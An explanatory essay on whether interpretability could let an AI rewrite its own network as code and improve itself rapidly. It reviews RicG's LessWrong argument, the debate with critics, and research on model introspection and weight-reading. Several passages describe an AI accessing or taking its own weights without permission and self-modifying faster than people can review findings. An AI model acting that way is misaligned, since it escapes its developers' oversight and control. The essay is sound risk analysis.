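# Interpretability as a path to algorithmic self-improvement

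## The argument that interpretability leads to runaway self-improvement

Algorithmic foom is a hypothetical process in which an AI system rapidly becomes much more capable by rewriting its own algorithms, without new hardware or training runs. One proposed way to start this process is interpretability, the study of what a trained neural network computes internally. The argument is that a system able to understand its own learned computations could rewrite them as ordinary code and then improve that code. Many people do interpretability research in the hope of making AI safer, but if the argument is right, their success would also create a risk of runaway self-improvement.

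### Networks, training and interpretability

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on numbers called weights, rather than on rules a person wrote. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1, the sum is −2 and the neuron outputs 0. If the second weight were 1, it would output 4. A large language model (LLM), the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, holds billions of weights in large tables called matrices, and most of its computation consists of multiplying matrices. The intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input are called its activations.

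The weights are set by training, not by hand. Training starts with random weights, runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over an enormous amount of data. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that this method amounts to asking a very flexible algorithm to be a bit more like each data point, and that it has left machine learning researchers in the habit of not thinking about what happens in the middle. The result is a program that works but that its makers cannot explain. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

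Interpretability researchers try to supply the missing explanation. Those working on mechanistic interpretability aim to recover the algorithm from the weights and activations, much as an engineer might reconstruct a program's source code from its compiled version. Ideally, the result would be an explicit algorithm, meaning a procedure whose steps a person can read, understand and edit one at a time.

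This is hard partly because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. Suppose a network for photographs must represent how strongly a picture shows a dog and how strongly it shows a car, but has only one internal number for both. It can store the dog's strength minus the car's. A dog at strength 0.8 gives +0.8, a car at strength 0.6 gives −0.6, and later parts of the network can tell the two apart by the sign. The scheme fails only when both appear at once. With the strengths above, the number is then 0.2, which later parts treat as a faint dog and no car. If the training photographs rarely show dogs and cars together, this failure barely affects the network's performance. But anyone who inspects the number will find that it has no single meaning, because it responds to both dogs and cars.

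### Foom

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. "Foom" is a scenario for what might follow. *Foom & Doom 1* (Steven Byrnes, 2025) describes the typical version, in which a small team builds a system that repeatedly improves itself, going from unimpressive to superintelligent within days or months on little computing power. Byrnes associates this scenario above all with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

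In foom, unlike ordinary progress, each gain makes the next one come faster. People often describe this using *k*, which in nuclear physics is the average number of new fissions that each fission sets off. In self-improvement, one unit of gain leads to *k* further units, those lead to *k*² more, and the total is 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ and so on. If *k* is 0.5, the total approaches 2. If *k* is 1.2, the tenth round of follow-on gains is about six times the size of the original gain. The formula then sets no limit on the total, which grows until something else, such as the speed of the hardware, stops it.

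### The scenario of May 2023

Many people thought language models ruled out foom. In the LessWrong question *What are the arguments for against foom*, the poster could not see how LLMs could foom when making one takes so much time and processing power. The poster allowed an exception for a model that understood itself well enough to alter its own nodes and expect an improvement, but guessed that such a model would already have to be more or less superintelligent. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Foom seems unlikely in the current LLM training paradigm*, agreed that foom within days looked very unlikely under current methods, but expected the field to move on from those methods soon.

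A LessWrong user named RicG built a scenario on that exception in *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* (2023). The post expanded a shorter one that RicG had published about twelve days earlier, then withdrawn after a reader warned that it might give someone the bad idea of letting an AGI look at itself. RicG returned to the subject because OpenAI had used GPT-4 to explain neurons in the older GPT-2, which RicG took as proof that a leading laboratory was already acting on that idea. The worried reader (apparently a user called the gears to ascension) thought that OpenAI's paper probably lowered the risk a little, since it moved toward letting humans check a system.

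RicG sets aside two other ways in which a system based on neural networks might improve quickly. AI could design better chips, which would make training cheaper and faster. It could also invent better network architectures, as people did when they moved from recurrent networks, which read text one step at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. Both routes still require training, so the objection about cost applies to them, and RicG wanted a path that avoids training altogether.

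The argument begins with an AGI that already outperforms humans in most domains. Its developers have used "prosaic" methods, meaning ordinary training without any deep theory of how minds work, to align it so that it pursues what they intend. At some point the system becomes good enough at interpretability to study its own network. RicG allows that this might take a couple of years of research. The system then writes down the algorithms that make it intelligent and replaces the network with them, turning a black box into a white box. It can now improve its own code as a programmer would, instead of altering weights and hoping for improvement. On this account, it needs only its weights and "pen and paper". It doesn't use the supercomputer that trained it, and any slowdown in the returns to more data or computing power stops mattering. RicG expects intelligence to accelerate for a good while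 before diminishing returns or hardware limits set in, because the step from evolved to designed thinking is so large.

"Pen and paper" is a figure of speech that leaves out the computation involved. The AGI needs hardware to run on while it thinks, and taking a network apart means running it repeatedly on chosen inputs. The phrase means that the improvement comes from reasoning about code, which takes few resources compared with a training run that lasts months.

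RicG adds that the conversion need not be complete. The system could be a "grey-box", in which some parts stay neural while it edits the rest. For example, an AGI's sense of beauty, if it had such a component, could remain a network without preventing the system from editing its other parts. This route also offers a reply to an older argument against runaway self-improvement, that a cautious AI would not build a successor because it could not be sure of the successor's aims. A system that edits its own code line by line can be surer of those aims than one that trains a new network without knowing what will result.

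About a month earlier, Nate Soares had published *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, which encouraged researchers to keep their work closed if it could significantly advance AI capabilities. Soares worried about what people would do with the insights. RicG adds that the reverse engineering itself can be automated, and that the AI doing it may be the one under study.

### Six premises

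RicG ends by listing eight assumptions "in no particular order". They make more sense as a chain of six premises, each depending on the ones before it.

| Premise | What it claims | Matching assumptions in RicG's list |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The AI can get at its own weights and at tools for analysing them | None |
| Reading | The AI or its tools can recover the algorithms inside the network | Turning networks into algorithms is possible |
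| Conversion | Those algorithms can take the form of explicit code that does the same work | The same assumption again |
| Gain | The code runs faster or works better than the network did | Hardware does not limit hard-coded intelligence much (the "shakiest" one) |
| Compounding | Code is easier to improve than weights, and improvements breed more improvements | Algorithms are easier to reason about; foom with *k* above 1 is possible; the ceiling on intelligence is far above what deep learning can reach |
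| Danger | Alignment does not survive the change | Capabilities generalise further than alignment; interpreting one AGI may teach little about aligning it; powerful AGIs will be widespread before anyone solves interpretability or alignment |

The list omits access because the scenario assumes it. Access is also the only premise that people could choose to make false, and RicG's proposed remedies target it by forbidding laboratories to let an AI examine itself. Others doubted that anyone would follow such a rule. *The risk reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, a LessWrong post from July 2023 that links to RicG's, considers the objection that nobody would give an AI such tools because the danger is obvious, and responds that people already use AI to optimise AI.

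RicG's list combines reading a network and converting what is found into a program in a single step, but the two should be separate. A researcher can learn that some group of neurons detects the names of cities without being able to write a program that detects them equally well. RicG supposes that a system smart enough for good interpretability work is "probably smart enough to make the jump". That is a guess about the system's ability, not a reason to think that what it finds in the network will be short enough to write out.

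RicG trusts the assumption under gain least, because graphics chips are already very good at multiplying matrices. Some made-up but realistic figures show why that matters. Multiplying a list of 4,096 numbers by a square matrix of that width takes about 17 million multiplications. A chip that performs a hundred trillion a second, many thousands of them in parallel, could in principle finish in well under a millionth of a second. Suppose an explicit algorithm gets the same result in only one million steps, but each step has to wait for the one before. At a billion steps a second, it takes a thousandth of a second, which is several thousand times as long even though it does a seventeenth of the work. An algorithm recovered from a network has to run faster than the network on existing hardware, which is well suited to running networks.

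Compounding depends on three of the eight assumptions. The first is that code is easier to reason about, which explains how the first improvement happens. The second is that *k* exceeds 1, which explains why the improvements don't die out. The third is that the ceiling is high, which leaves room for further improvements. A system could satisfy the first assumption and still stall after one round of tidying up.

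Someone could accept the argument up to and including compounding self-improvement but doubt that the result would be dangerous, expecting a well-aligned system to stay aligned while it rewrote itself. RicG disagrees, partly because even a complete understanding of the system's algorithms might not reveal anything that looks like a goal. In an exchange with the commenter red75prime, found among RicG's collected comments and replies, RicG did not expect goals to be "explicitly written down in the network" and saw them as an observer's descriptions of a system's behaviour.

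The premises of this argument are less likely to all be true than any one of them is. If each had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all were true would be about 12 per cent. The 70 per cent figure is only an illustration, but a reader who finds every step fairly plausible can still reasonably doubt the conclusion.

### A simple path, or no known route

The most useful discussion under the post is a long exchange between RicG and Seth Herd, a commenter who mentions a couple of decades of work on neural networks and human cognition. Herd began by restating the argument: better self-knowledge will make it easier for an AGI to improve itself. He added that most people in alignment have in mind interpretation by outside AI tools, not a system interpreting itself, and suggested that RicG's post draw that distinction. RicG answered that the means did not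 matter: "I don't know how, I just wanted to point out the simple path". Herd replied that he saw no simple path from interpretability to algorithmic foom: "What NNs do can't be turned into an algorithm by any known route."

The two are partly arguing about different things, because "simple path" and "no known route" combine three separate questions: whether a path exists, whether anyone knows it, and whether following it would take little time and few resources.

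RicG offered Herd several arguments that a path is possible. One was that researchers had worked out how a small transformer learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Another was that intelligence can surely run on algorithms as well as on networks, so some correspondence between the two must exist. A third was that a network is only linear algebra with some non-linear functions in between, which anyone could write out as one large formula or approximate with a polynomial.

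This last argument proves less than it seems to. A network is already a formula, so printing out its weights would be a conversion of sorts, but the printout would have none of the readable steps that make code easier to improve. Polynomials have the same problem, since a general cubic polynomial in 1,000 variables has about 168 million coefficients. Conversion of this kind is certainly possible, but it doesn't help RicG's argument. The open question is whether a large network has an equivalent that is also compact and legible. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford website, responds to the view that faithful explanations must grow along with the systems they explain, until they are useless to us. If that view is right, conversion fails at least for human readers, though a machine with a far larger working memory might still cope.

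Herd said that no route was known, and RicG had just admitted to not knowing one. This counts against the scenario less than it might appear to, because the scenario has an AI more capable than any human researcher searching for one. But it does remove most of the grounds for confidence, since nobody can estimate what resources a method will need, or how much of a network it will cover, before the method exists.

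The remaining disagreement, over simplicity, is real. RicG's path is simple to state, and the post gives it as a formula: interpretability plus automation leads to foom. Herd took "simple" to mean easy to carry out, and foom does need something close to that, because it is a claim about speed. If every round of reading and conversion took years and a warehouse of chips, the system would improve itself at about the pace of a research field. The couple of years RicG gives for the first round is compatible with foom only if later rounds are much faster.

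Herd immediately granted that some parts of a network's reasoning might be adaptable to algorithms, and said that RicG's point therefore stood. He came to regard the idea as "one more route to self-improvement", a minor concern compared with others, and he firmly denied that fully reverse engineering a network was practical. RicG conceded that the title was somewhat exaggerated, and by the end described the post as mainly an answer to people who say that foom is impossible because training is expensive. To refute them, it is enough that a path could exist, even if nobody knows what it is. The claim in the title requires a path that an AI could find and quickly apply to enough of its own network to matter.

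## Self-interpretation and interpretation by outside tools

In the comments on *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide*, RicG dismissed Seth Herd's distinction between self-interpretation and interpretation by outside tools. RicG argued that the tools that let people look inside a network would also help an AGI reason about itself, and that the AGI could develop better ones if it needed them. Herd partly agreed. He thought developers would probably give an AGI such tools if that made it more capable, and he expected that it would.

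But the access premise concerns a system's own weights, and "self-interpretation" can mean several things that don't all involve them.

| Case | What the AI needs | Who receives the findings | Does the access premise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introspection: the model answers questions about its own workings | Nothing beyond its ordinary running | The model and whoever reads its answers | No; at most it draws on its activations |
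| Own weights: the model runs analysis tools on the file that holds its weights | The file, the tools, and computing power to run itself on test inputs | The model | Yes |
| Copy or twin: the model studies another network like itself | For an exact copy, the same file; for a separately trained twin, data and computing power for a training run | The model | Yes for a copy; for a twin, only as far as the two networks resemble each other |
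| Outside tools: separate software or AI systems study the network on people's behalf | Nothing | People | No, unless someone passes on the tools or the findings |

Whether a model can access its own weights depends mostly on who controls the file that contains them. Meta and Alibaba publish the weights of many Llama and Qwen models, so a program running on one of those models could download that model's weights. Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, so Claude could access them only if the company allowed it or if Claude took them without permission. Findings meant for people can also reach a model more slowly, if researchers publish them and a later model trains on the publications.

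### Whether a network would need a larger network to understand it

Another commenter under RicG's post doubted that a network could interpret itself at all. Because of superposition, a large network seems to simulate a larger one, so understanding it would take a larger network, which would need a still larger one to understand it, and so on. The commenter added that reading only parts of the network would not be enough.

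Llama-3.1-8B has about eight billion weights but passes only 4,096 numbers from layer to layer for each token (a word or piece of a word), which is too few to represent all its weights in a single step.

RicG replied that networks seem to learn in modules, so an AI could interpret them piece by piece. RicG's example was induction heads, small parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help repeat what followed it. RicG added that mechanistic interpretability would hardly exist as a field if networks had no such parts. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because researchers can sustain a field for years by studying only the parts that are easy to interpret.

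As far as memory goes, though, the reply doesn't need modules. A model can load one matrix, analyse it, write its findings to a file, and go on to the next matrix with an empty memory. Later it reads the notes instead of the weights. Even one matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, printed as text, would be too long for a language model to read at once, so it would use a program to search the matrix for patterns, as human researchers do. Programmers maintain software of millions of lines in roughly this way, without any of them having the whole program in mind. The regress arises only if the network must hold all of the understanding at once.

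One might still suspect a paradox in a system that has a complete description of itself. Consider this instruction:

> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instructions ends up with the same text they started from. Programs that print their own text in the same way are called quines, and programmers have written them in many languages. A quine uses one piece of text both as instructions to follow and as material to copy, so it doesn't need to contain a full copy of itself, with another full copy inside that, and so on.

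The logician Stephen Kleene proved a general version, the recursion theorem, in 1938. Let *f*(*e*, *x*) be any computation on the text *e* of a program and an input *x*. The theorem states that some program *p* gives *f*(*p*, *x*) for every *x*, so that *p* does to its own text whatever *f* does to a text supplied from outside. To construct it:

1. For any program text *y* that takes two inputs, let *d*(*y*) be the program that takes *x* and runs *y* on the pair (*y*, *x*).
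2. Write a program *q* that takes (*y*, *x*) and computes *f*(*d*(*y*), *x*).
3. Let *p* be *d*(*q*). Running *p* on *x* means running *q* on (*q*, *x*), which computes *f*(*d*(*q*), *x*). Since *d*(*q*) is *p*, this is *f*(*p*, *x*).

If *f* lists the subroutines of whatever program it receives, *p* lists its own. A network whose weights are stored on a disk doesn't need this construction, because it can open the file like any other. Computability theory limits what a program can work out about itself, but the same limits apply when it analyses other programs. For example, Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. A single pass through a language model, however, always stops after a fixed number of steps.

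Large networks are still hard to understand. Kleene's theorem takes the analysis *f* as given, and nobody has a complete one for a large network. A complete analysis would also be very long. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a published dictionary that splits the activations after each layer of Llama-3.1-8B into about 131,000 features, or roughly four million for the whole model. At ten words each, the labels alone would run to 40 million words, and they would not explain how the features act on one another. The full analysis would be easy to store, but producing it, checking it and fitting it together would take a lot of work. An outside system of equal ability would have to do the same work, so the difficulty applies to reading large networks in general and gives no special reason to think that a network can't read itself.

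### Copies and twins

Someone else in the thread asked whether forbidding self-inspection would be enough if the AI could gain access to other computers. It might train a twin on similar data, test the twin until its abilities matched, and then look at the twin's weights. Someone pointed out in reply that the twin would have different weights. If training had given the original a goal that only resembled what its developers wanted, the twin would probably have picked up a different wrong goal. The original could learn something about its own abilities by studying the twin, but less than it could from its own weights.

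This is a good objection to learning about oneself from a retrained twin. It does not apply to an exact copy, which has the same weights and computes the same things from the same inputs. RicG treated the distinction as minor and wanted to keep an AGI away from every copy of itself.

How much a twin would reveal depends on how similar separately trained networks are. Networks trained on similar tasks may learn similar algorithms, even if they encode them differently, and circuits that recur across models give this some support. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish this claim from the claim that the internal representations themselves converge, for which they find the evidence thinner and more fragile. They warn that even a complete understanding of one model may not carry over to another if only the algorithms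 are alike.

For RicG's scenario, a twin may still be good enough. A system can take a better planning algorithm from the twin even if its own network plans differently. But using a twin undermines RicG's answer to the objection that a cautious AI would not build a successor with uncertain aims, because code recovered from the twin may carry the twin's aims. The twin also requires a training run, the expense the scenario was supposed to avoid, although one run might serve for many later improvements.

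### Predicting one's own behaviour

If introspection worked, it would take less work than interpreting a model with outside tools. Researchers usually ask whether a model has privileged access, a term that *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) takes from the philosophy of mind. A person feels their own hunger, while others have to infer it from outward signs. For a language model, the question is whether its reports about itself depend on internal states that an outside observer can't get at.

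In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained a model on 30,000 examples to answer questions about its own behaviour, such as what the second character of its answer to a prompt would be. They trained a second model on the same kind of facts about the first, then tested both on types of prompt that neither had seen in training. Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8 per cent of the time. In the other direction, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4 per cent of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6 per cent of the time. More data did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at 35.2 per cent.

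When Binder and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to behave differently, without giving it new facts about itself, its predictions of its own behaviour matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. This is hard to explain if the model had only memorised how it used to behave.

The advantage did not extend to predicting features of long outputs, such as the main character of a story the model would write. On these questions, models did no better than guessing the most common answer. They also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or the question "Are you sure?" would sway them. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly in 74.5 per cent of those cases, compared with 76.5 per cent for GPT-4o predicting Llama's.

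Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. Asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", a model might work out "Fuji" internally and then pick out the "u". That would explain the trouble with long outputs, which don't fit into one pass through the network. It would also make the ability nearly useless for conversion, because a model can run a computation and see its result without knowing how the computation works.

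Later tests of this kind have had conflicting results. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that a model might predict itself better than it predicts another model merely because the two differ in training data or in what they learn easily. According to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that paper found that models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical tracked their own probabilities no better than other models' probabilities.

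In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a Llama and a Qwen model each learned to predict how changes to a prompt would alter a model's answers. Each predicted the other model's answers as well as that model predicted its own. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) likewise found that models had no consistent advantage in explaining themselves, and concluded that the explainer's general ability mattered at least as much as whether it was explaining itself.

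*Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports a contrary result. It trained a model on explanations of how the model's original version behaved. Training changed the model's behaviour, and its explanations fit the new behaviour better than the old behaviour they had been based on. Another model trained to explain this one matched its behaviour 78.5 per cent of the time, less often than the model's own explanations did. Models therefore probably do have an advantage in explaining themselves on some tasks, but nobody can yet predict which ones.

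### Noticing a change inside the network

Predictions of behaviour test self-knowledge only indirectly. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models could notice changes to their own activations. To obtain a pattern for a concept such as "dust", he took the model's activations on a prompt about dust and subtracted its average activations on prompts about other words. He then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought.

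At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. A trial counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so that it could not infer the answer from its own words. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The same injections did not make it say "yes" more often to unrelated questions, which counts against a general bias towards agreeing.

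Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent". For example, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Success also varied widely by concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a similar experiment with 500 concepts, in which the detection rate was below 32 per cent for 258 of them.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) suspected that models detect only that something is odd. They added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern on his version of the test. But the models often classed the obsession prompts as injections too, and still could not tell the two apart when offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer.

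Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment in which models learned from examples to predict labels computed from their own activations. They replaced the labels with ones based on an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the meaning of the text. A model able to read its activations could in principle have predicted the new labels perfectly, but accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label. This is the more damaging result for self-interpretation, because a system trying to recover its own algorithms must be able to examine any internal pattern, including those that match no familiar concept.

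Outside tools can sometimes detect what a model's own answer leaves out. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek et al., 2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights normally denied that anyone had injected a concept into its earlier context. However, translating the activations of its intermediate layers into the words those layers favour revealed clear signs of detection, which faded in the last layers. When the model was given a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, with only 0.6 per cent more false alarms. Models may therefore detect more about themselves than they report, and a test with a single prompt could miss this.

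Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, compared a model's self-reports with an outside tool. They used OLMo 3, whose developers publish the weights from every stage of training. They gave the model nine numbered sentences to read, altered its activations during one of them, and asked it which one. A probe, a simple classifier trained separately, also predicted which sentence it was from the model's activations.

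| Stage of training | Probe correct | Model correct |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The released model's accuracy dropped to 37.7 per cent when the alteration was made seven layers in rather than at the first layer. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which learned from 288 labelled examples while the model had none. Rubin and colleagues also chose the main setting after seeing results from many, and an artificial disturbance may differ from the model's ordinary computation. Still, a probe could locate the alteration 37.2 per cent of the time even in a network with random weights, well above the one in nine expected by chance. The information is so easy to extract that a model's ability to report it is poor evidence of any wider ability to examine its own internal states.

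### Training a model to explain itself

The best case for self-interpretation comes from Li and colleagues, because their models had to describe internal workings and not just detect a disturbance. They first used established interpretability techniques to collect correct answers to three kinds of question:

- **Features.** What sort of text activates this feature? An answer might be "city names".
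- **Activation patching.** If activations from "Rome is the capital of" replace the corresponding ones for "Paris is the capital of", does the answer change, and to what?
- **Input ablation.** If someone removes a hint from a multiple-choice question, does the answer change, and to what?

They then trained models to give these answers directly. The share of exactly correct answers was as follows when Qwen3-8B was the network to explain.

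| Explainer | Activation patching | Input ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The untrained model could hardly explain itself. After training, it had a clear advantage over the outsider, including on hints, where Binder and colleagues had found none.

The feature-description results suggest where a model's advantage in explaining itself comes from. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 for describing its own features. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3 on the same task, but Llama-3.1-8B's predecessor, Llama-3-8B, scored 77.0. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 12.6 for describing whole activations, but 33.8 after the researchers trained a layer to translate between the two models' internal formats. Li and colleagues conclude that an explainer does well when its activations resemble those of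 the network it explains. A close relative can therefore stand in for the model itself, but it doesn't follow that a model trained the same way from new random weights could.

This was not quite self-interpretation. The researchers chose the feature or activation and gave it to the explainer, a retrained copy of the network under study, so the explainer did not search its own weights. It also learned from answers supplied by outside tools, and Li and colleagues insist that such tools must keep checking its explanations wherever the stakes are high.

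The copy did, however, need less training data. With 0.8 per cent of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71 per cent of its eventual score on its own held-out features, whereas Qwen3-8B reached 35 per cent of its lower eventual score. This difference is useful when an account must cover millions of features. Barez and colleagues caution that later work found standard tests of this type of explainer could be solved without any access to the network's internals.

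### What self-interpretation adds

Barez and colleagues judge privileged access to be "possible" for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but neither universal nor reliable. Even reliable privileged access would be an advantage mainly over observers who see only a model's behaviour, and interpretability tools can record every weight and activation. If a network turns out to be the best explainer of itself, people can copy it and train the copy as their tool, as researchers already do. So it seems that a well-equipped outsider could discover any fact about a network's computation that the network itself could.

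The scenario does not need introspection either. A system with no insight into itself would fully satisfy the access premise if it could open its weights file and run analysis programs on it. Without that access, a system that could introspect like Opus 4.1 would have only an occasional one-word report about a concept, which is very far from an algorithm it could rewrite.

Self-interpretation changes only where the findings go. Findings from outside tools go to people, who take time to read them and may decide not to act. A system that analyses its own weights can start on the next change immediately, and RicG's scenario depends on that speed. But access to its own weights does not help a system unless it can interpret them, which takes the same skill as analysing any other network of its size.

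## How well AI systems can read a neural network

In May 2023, OpenAI ran the experiment that prompted RicG's post. It used GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model with 307,200 neurons. OpenAI first gave GPT-4 passages of text with a neuron's activation beside each token, and GPT-4 proposed a short description of what activated the neuron. In a second run, GPT-4 received only the description and predicted the neuron's activation on each token of a passage. The researchers scored the description by the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. A description such as "city names" scores close to 1 only if the neuron responds to nearly all cities and to little else.

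Just over 1,000 descriptions, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or higher, and OpenAI acknowledged that the great majority scored poorly. Superposition probably explains part of the low scores, because a neuron with several unrelated meanings has no good short description. But even perfect scores would not have shown that AI systems can read a neural network, because a description of when a neuron is active doesn't explain how the network computes that activation or how it uses it.

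GPT-4 could only comment on the data it received, but later systems chose their own experiments. In 2024, MIT researchers built MAIA, an agent consisting of a language model that can process images and tools for generating and editing them. MAIA could guess what a neuron in an image network detects, make images to test the guess, and revise it. Other researchers trained networks called meta-models to predict facts about another network directly from its weights. Atkinson (2024) notes in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that much of this work predicted how a network was trained or how well it would perform, which falls far short of recovering its algorithm.

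### Naming a game from the weights

In November 2026 four MIT researchers reported that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, could read neural network weights as plain text. OpenAI had released Astra as its flagship model in September. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) claimed that it could "natively" read and write weights, "well past what we'd expect from humans or conventional algorithms", and predicted that language models would soon optimise networks by reasoning about their weights. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, some observers speculated that a future AI could adjust its own weights and start a runaway process of self-improvement.

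The simplest test used four small networks that had learned by trial and error to play versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway on a ten-by-ten grid. Astra received each network's 17,253 weights as a list of numbers and had to name the game in a single reply, without running code or the network. It named all four correctly and reported 99 per cent confidence in its answer for Breakout.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute started checking these results the next day and spent three days on it. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), they showed each of the four networks three times to Astra and three times to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Both models named the game in 12 of 12 attempts. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models' accuracy fell to chance. Shuffling changes only the positions of the weights,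 so the models must have been using those positions rather than guessing from the prompt or the general look of the numbers.

The ability is recent. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks, while Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, got 28 of 29 answers right. Goworek and colleagues suspect that the gains came from further training of existing models, perhaps on long coding tasks, or from the growing interpretability literature in newer models' training data. They have only indirect evidence, such as the fact that OpenAI's newer models split text into tokens exactly as an older one did, which would be less likely if the company had trained them from scratch.

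A few runs of a smaller model can be misleading. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) reported that the model correctly named Breakout, Pong and Pac-Man, taking 46 to 65 minutes for each. The Turing team ran the same model 33 times per game. It was right in 50 of 132 attempts, compared with 17 of 116 on shuffled weights. The model does get some information from the weights, but at the success rates the team measured for Breakout, Pong and Pac-Man, it would name all three correctly about one time in twenty. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did little better on real weights than on shuffled ones, and it answered "Pac-Man" for seven of eight shuffled game networks, with a median confidence of 80 per cent.

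### Why the games were easy to recognise

The prompt gave the models a lot of information about the weights. Each network takes in five grids of 100 cells, labelled by role, such as the player's piece, moving objects, rewards or obstacles. Each of these 500 inputs feeds 32 neurons, so 16,000 of the 17,253 weights (93 per cent) connect to an input that represents a known cell and kind of object.

In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) turned neural network weights into a picture with three lines of Python. For each cell, the code squares the 32 outgoing weights, adds the squares and takes the square root. Plotting the results for the player's piece in Breakout gives a bright line along the bottom row, where the paddle moves. In Pac-Man, the corridors of the maze appear.

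The pictures are so clear because each training step shifts a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. If the paddle never enters a cell, the paddle input for that cell is always 0, so its weight keeps the small random value it started with. The first layer's weights therefore show where each kind of object appeared during training.

Goedecke thinks a smart human researcher could do everything in Takehi and colleagues' post, and that most people could recognise at least three of the games from the pictures. He grants that doing these sums without code is superhuman mental arithmetic, but doesn't consider it superhuman research. Takehi and colleagues also had Astra name the shapes that three small image-generating networks draw. It got all three right, although it described outlines and the networks draw filled shapes. Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that the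 last layer of such a network connects to pixels, so its weights already look roughly like the shape.

### New games

Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games outside the original experiment, using the same grid and labels, to test whether Astra could read more than the layout. Astra had three attempts at each.

One game was Whac-A-Mole. Moles pop up in nine fixed holes, and the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the action that normally means "do nothing". Astra found the nine holes, found that some of them held something dangerous, and named the game every time. It was clearly working from the weights, because in an earlier network that had less training and used only six of the holes, it found exactly those six. But it wrongly inferred that the player collects moles by stepping on them and avoids the hitting action.

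In another game, the player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra described something that drops, steers around moving hazards and reaches a moving target on the bottom row. It also correctly noted that "up" has the same effect as doing nothing. The asteroid can't climb. Astra never noticed that the ship fires the hazards, and it called the game Frogger all three times.

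The last game is a shooter in which the player stays on the middle row and the "up" and "down" actions fire shots. In one of three attempts, Astra identified more than the layout. It reasoned that if the player never leaves its row but "up" and "down" have strong, specialised weights, those actions must do something other than move the player. It suggested, with 64 per cent confidence, that they fire at targets above and below. In the other two attempts, it described the targets as things to catch. It never found the rule that a missed shot wraps around the screen and can hit the player from behind.

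*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the complete weights of small image classifiers, again as text and without tools. Opus recovered some real structure, then filled the gaps with familiar templates, much as Astra tended to name a familiar game. In one case it identified a geometric frog in a network that had learned to recognise patches of forest in satellite images. The test covered only one model and one family of small networks, but together with the Turing results it suggests that a model's fluent account of a network can mix what it found with what it expected, without distinguishing the two.

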